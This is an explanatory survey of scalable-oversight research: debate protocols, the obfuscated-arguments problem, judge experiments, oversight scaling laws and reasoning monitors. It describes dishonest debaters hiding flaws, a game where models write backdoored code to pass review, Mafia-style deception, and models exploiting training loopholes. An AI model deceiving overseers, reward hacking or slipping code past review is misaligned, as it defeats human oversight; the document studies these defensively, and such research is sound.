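*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that a judge can also settle every PSPACE question without a debate, by questioning a single adviser and making random choices. But the theorem applies only to mathematically precise tasks, and it fails when the calculation has to consult human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-adviser protocols for calculations that consult human judgement.

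Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the game of Go. A novice who can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good can still count the score after two copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end. But a game between copies may not expose a mistake they share, such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones.

### Flaws that neither side can find

When the debaters' compute is limited, a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debates between people about physics questions.

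*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two enormous primes that neither debater can find. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that x is prime anyway. To defend the claim, she splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor of x.

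Nine of these ten statements are true. Bob knows that one is false but can only guess which. Alice splits the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. Once Bob guesses wrong, everything Alice says afterwards is true, so the judge's final check supports her. Bob has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing right in each of the first three rounds.

The judge can't simply believe a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. In this example Bob could explain the quick test instead, but many questions have no such test. A high-budget run might write a long proof of a false result, and a second run might suspect from experience with similar problems that the result is false, but not find the faulty step.

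### Two protocols for debaters with limited compute

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Bob reads the argument and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side can win even against a liar with unlimited compute, because every step is written out and can be checked by itself.

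This works only for arguments that a person with enough time could check step by step. For a computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The debaters must also accurately predict how a person would judge each step.

One version of the protocol allows for people disagreeing about whether a step is sound. Alice states the probability that a person would approve the step, and the judge collects opinions on the step in dispute. The number of opinions doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small changes in these probabilities can affect the conclusion. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million opinions when K = 1, although a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this.

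*Prover-estimator debate* doesn't require the whole argument. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one to split next. She earns a reward whenever Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with an earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

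In the example with prime numbers, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no divisor. Alice will probably pick a range without one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same again, the next estimate is off by about one point. Bob never has to find the flaw, because Alice gains very little by hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with compute comparable to Alice's can keep a dishonest Alice's gains small, on average over many questions. "Comparable" is loose here, because the bound on Bob's compute includes the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing the strategy needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one.

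An honest Alice can win if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, mistakes in a few of them don't change what the majority found. A mathematical proof is much less stable, because one false step ruins it, so the protocol may reject correct proofs. (The original version of the theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

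The protocols make different assumptions about compute:

| Protocol | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | Quick checks |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Enough to write or check the full argument | Unlimited | A number of judgements that doesn't grow with the argument |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | The prover's compute times a factor that depends on the debate's size | Limited | A verdict on the final subclaim |

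In each of them, only the judge can work with little compute. An operator who used debate to check a high-budget run would also have to pay for a second one.

### Judges who can't see the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates between language models. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters argued for opposite ones over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, Khan and colleagues also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right half the time and wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. The judges' accuracy was:

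| Help for the judge | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one with full access. Debate transcripts had at most 900 words (roughly 1,200 tokens), about a sixth of the story's length.

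Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' strength while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They strengthened debaters with best-of-n, using another model call to pick the most persuasive of up to 32 drafts. This resembles widening the compute gap, since only the debaters use more compute. They ranked 20 debaters by Elo, then had each one debate a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

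In consultancy, best-of-n selects arguments that fool the judge, and no opponent replies to them. In debate, the opponent gets the same number of extra drafts and can use them to reply. Debate may therefore protect an overseer with little compute against some of the optimization that makes best-of-n risky in consultancy. However, the debaters' strength depended more on the model than on the number of drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving at about 16 drafts.

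The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments. Judges were less accurate when debaters could only argue, and more accurate when debaters could only quote. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had picked poor quotations.

### Judges who have the same information

Two runs of one model usually have the same information, but one does more work with it. A judge who can see everything the debaters see is therefore a closer match for an overseer with little compute. Experiments that hide the story from the judge are relevant when the overseer lacks the compute to read all the evidence, such as a large codebase, and the debaters can direct it to the important lines.

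*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did better when they could read the article themselves.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the results were mixed:

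| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

The last row comes close to low-budget oversight. The debaters and the judge were copies of the same model. Each debater made three statements and chose each one from four drafts, so the two debaters wrote 24 drafts per question. They also reasoned privately before their arguments, while the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. The judge was less accurate after the debate than when it answered the question without one.

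Khan and colleagues had seen much the same with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters. Debate did worse than GPT-4 alone on all ten benchmarks except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The comparison was demanding because they used the best of several ways of prompting GPT-4 alone. They suggest that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

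These results are discouraging, but they come from models that predate today's long reasoning. The debaters used their extra compute mostly to make their assigned answers persuasive, even wrong ones, rather than to find the right one. A modern model run with a high compute budget may solve a problem that the low-budget judge can't, which gives the honest debater something useful to add.

Kenton and colleagues also found that letting the judge reason before its verdict either lowered its accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspect that weaker judges then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. Using four drafts instead of one, or three rounds instead of one, didn't clearly help either.

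Debate beat consultancy on all types of task. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in several studies this advantage comes from experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it believed. The judges tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

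### A single critique

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped the assigned sides. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or logic puzzle and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker judge, who can see the whole problem, then says whether the solution is right. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. They compared the results with those of a judge who heard only the proposer:

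| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and false alarms changed little. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so an operator could skip the rebuttals to save compute.

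The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of testing it. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

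All five pairings used different models for the critic and the judge. If the critic and judge were the same model with different compute budgets, the critic should have an advantage wherever extra effort improves checking, as it did for Pandit and colleagues' proofs. It would have little advantage on facts that the model never learned. The judge could need little compute when the critic names an input on which a program fails, because the judge only has to work through that one case. But a judge with a small budget may be especially likely to accept the critic's claim without checking it.

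Language models may also be worse than people at learning from a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgements after the debates, but the weaker models did not.

When critics erred in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, they usually approved wrong solutions and rarely invented flaws. If the critic shares a misconception with the proposer and the judge, its agreement might make the judge more confident, although it adds no independent evidence.

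## Oversight games: how success falls as the gap grows

Most experiments so far tested only a few pairings of an overseer with a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap between the two widens. They had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive the other, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to predict how often the overseer would succeed at wider gaps.

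### Two ratings for each model

In each game, the models played both sides against one another. Engels and colleagues used the win rates to give every model two Elo ratings, one as the overseer and one as the overseen side. A model may be good at spotting a false argument and poor at making one, so a single rating would mix the two skills. As in chess, the difference between the two players' ratings predicts the overseer's chance of winning.

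They then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' answers they prefer.

They expected each curve to be flat, then rise, then flatten again. Below the minimum ability needed to play a game at all, small improvements don't help. Above it, the rating in the game rises by m points for each point of general ability, where m is the slope. Once the model plays as well as the game allows, further ability adds nothing.

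The first test was a simple game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings showed all three parts of the curve. Once a model had found the winning strategy, being more capable made no difference.

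### Why the two slopes matter

On the rising parts of the curves, let a be the overseer's slope and b the overseen side's slope. If the overseer has general ability g and the other model is D points more capable, the overseer's lead in the game is

L + (a − b) · g − b · D

where L is its lead over an equally capable model at g = 0. Each extra point of gap costs the overseer b points. If both models improve by the same amount, so that the gap stays the same, the lead changes by a − b for each point of improvement.

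Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1 and the overseer leads by 100 points, which gives it a 64% chance of success. If both models then gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer gains 200 points in the game and its opponent gains 400. The overseer now trails by 100 points, and its chance of success falls to 36%.

The four games had quite different slopes:

| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 points |
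|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

These predictions already assume that the operator divides the gap into the best number of smaller steps. The predicted rates are lower for still wider gaps.

In the debate game, where the judge was the overseer, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not, probably because each debater faced an equally improved opponent. With b close to zero, a wider gap barely hurts the judge's performance. The pattern held on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth, greater capability helped neither side much. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set.

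The 51.7% is only slightly better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. A flat curve for the debaters means that stronger debaters don't make the judge less accurate, but the judge may not have been very accurate to begin with.

In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the other players is secretly working against them. Both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers improved faster, but they started from such a low level that their predicted success at a gap of 400 is only 13.5%. Villagers who voted at random would almost never win.

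Backdoor Code, a code-review game, was the only game in which the overseen side gained faster than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced an entry that met the game's requirements. Among entries that met them, those from stronger models were no more likely to pass the review. The slope therefore reflects skill at a difficult programming task more than an ability to write code that is hard to check.

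### Crossing a wide gap in small steps

An operator could try to divide a wide gap into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. With one model at several inference budgets, a low-effort run would check a medium-effort run, which would check a high-effort run.

Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and d the gap between their ratings in the game. If both slopes are 1 and the operator uses n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

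(1 + 10^((d − D + D/n)/400))^(−n)

If the general gap is 500 points and the game gap is 300, an overseer leads an equally capable opponent by 200 points. It trails the final model by 300, because that model has an extra 500 points.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |
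| 5 | 100 | 64% | 11% |

Smaller steps are easier because each overseer is closer in ability to the model it checks. But all the steps have to succeed, so their chances multiply. With two steps, the chance that both succeed is 18%. With three smaller steps, the chance that the first two succeed is 30%, but the third lowers the overall chance to 16%.

Even with tiny steps, each step's success rate can't exceed the rate against an equally capable opponent, which is 76% for a lead of 200 points. All ten steps in a sequence would succeed 3% of the time.

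A chain works much better in a game that strongly favours the overseer. With a general gap of 1,000 points and a game gap of 200, an overseer would lead an equally capable opponent by 800 points. A single step then succeeds 24% of the time, and a chain of five succeeds 86% of the time. If the overseer has no lead over an equally capable opponent, a single step is best, because each added step has at most an even chance of success.

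For a chain of effort levels, it is therefore most useful to measure how reliably a run checks another run at the *same* effort. If that check succeeds 76% of the time, and wider gaps make checking harder, two independent steps would both succeed at most 58% of the time. The chain would be worth building only if a single check across the whole gap succeeded less often than that.

However, two runs of the same model may not fail independently. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 43% of the time. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would also succeed 43% of the time, instead of 18%. Even then, a fault that rests on a misconception the runs share would pass every step. The method also assumes that the first overseer is trustworthy, but a low-effort run shares any unwanted aim of the run it checks.

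Small steps have helped in some training experiments, including one where Burns and colleagues added intermediate supervisors for chess puzzles. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that trains in each round on its own labels for slightly harder problems. It builds each label from answers to simpler problems, for example by adding two long numbers in blocks. These labels are better than the model's direct answers if solving and combining the parts introduces less total error than the model usually makes on the whole problem. But small steps did not make up for a poor starting point on a grid route-finding task, where models that started out weaker stopped improving sooner under the same 12-round schedule.

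### What the ratings leave out

The models in these games differed in size, training and knowledge as well as in how much they reasoned, so the gap between two models combines several advantages. A larger inference budget would provide only one of them. Engels and colleagues also prompted the models to play adversarial roles, and a model trained to work against its overseer might behave differently.

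The 400-point predictions go beyond the data, since the models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a gap of at most 274 points. The predictions assume that the fitted lines continue and that neither side reaches the upper flat part of its curve. They would be too pessimistic if the overseen side levelled off first, and too optimistic if the overseer did.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one. *Import AI 411* (Clark, 2025) summarises a review that found some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the site and released only the best-scoring one. Meta tested as many as 27 in a month. This is best-of-n selection with human voters as the scorer, and it can raise a model's rating without making the model more capable.

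These points also don't convert into chess Elo or into doublings of compute. A gap of 400 means an expected score of 91% on either scale, but the contest here is a vote on two answers rather than a chess game. Dividing 400 by a chess engine's Elo gain per doubling of search would not show how much extra reasoning separates two language models.

Later work also casts doubt on whether one number can measure general ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a version of Mafia, in *Game Arena*. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. *Game Arena* also found that an ordinary Elo rating for Werewolf mixed a model's skill with the luck of being given an easier role. Engels and colleagues partly avoided this problem by rating the two sides separately.

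Costa and Vicente (*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, 2025) studied a smaller version of Mafia that resembles a debate. A detective who knows the truth and a Mafia member who denies it both try to persuade a villager. Ten models played 14,000 games. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini identified the Mafia member 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a more advanced model, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

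They also used a different formula, which predicted results for combinations of models that they had left out of the fitting fairly well:

log-odds that the Mafia member wins = v · (m − d)

Here m is the Mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. A villager with v = 0 is right half the time, regardless of the other players' skill. The Elo formula gives an overseer that falls far enough behind almost no chance of success, which can't be right for a judge who could guess between two answers. The multiplying form therefore seems better suited to debate at wide gaps.

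An overseer's failures may also have little to do with its ability. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible score on a monitoring task, which a 20-line program could reach. The more capable models did not clearly do better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. When seven of them were given the procedure to follow, their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. An operator whose low-compute overseer performs poorly might therefore gain more from improving its instructions than from narrowing the compute gap.

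### Changing the amount of compute

Clark suggests that a weak overseer might cope with a much more capable system if it could take, say, 100 actions for each of the system's. Engels and colleagues did not test this, and the extra actions would use up much of the compute that a low-budget overseer is meant to save. Extra attempts may not replace longer reasoning either, as Pandit and colleagues found when they combined many low-effort judgements of a proof.

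In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), overseers with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in their training. Larger overseers caught more of this behaviour, but it was harder to catch in stronger models. The largest overseer did little better than the middle one, despite being five times its size.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) is the closest study to one with two inference budgets. A monitor read a model's reasoning and predicted something about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor's score was the share of cases with the behaviour that it caught, multiplied by the share of cases without it that it correctly passed, so random guessing would score 0.25. When a weak monitor watched a strong model, giving the monitor more inference compute improved its score.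 Each unit of compute helped more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and answers.

Giving the monitored model more compute usually made it easier to monitor, because its longer reasoning revealed more about what it was doing. A smaller model at higher effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute in total. In Engels and colleagues' terms, the overseen side's slope might even be negative when only its inference budget changes.

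That would help low-budget oversight, but the overseer has to read the reasoning, and 50,000 tokens may exceed its budget. Most of the tests used GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as the monitor. The monitor's task was mostly to determine what a model had done or why. An overseer checking whether a long proof is correct can read every step of the reasoning and still miss an error.
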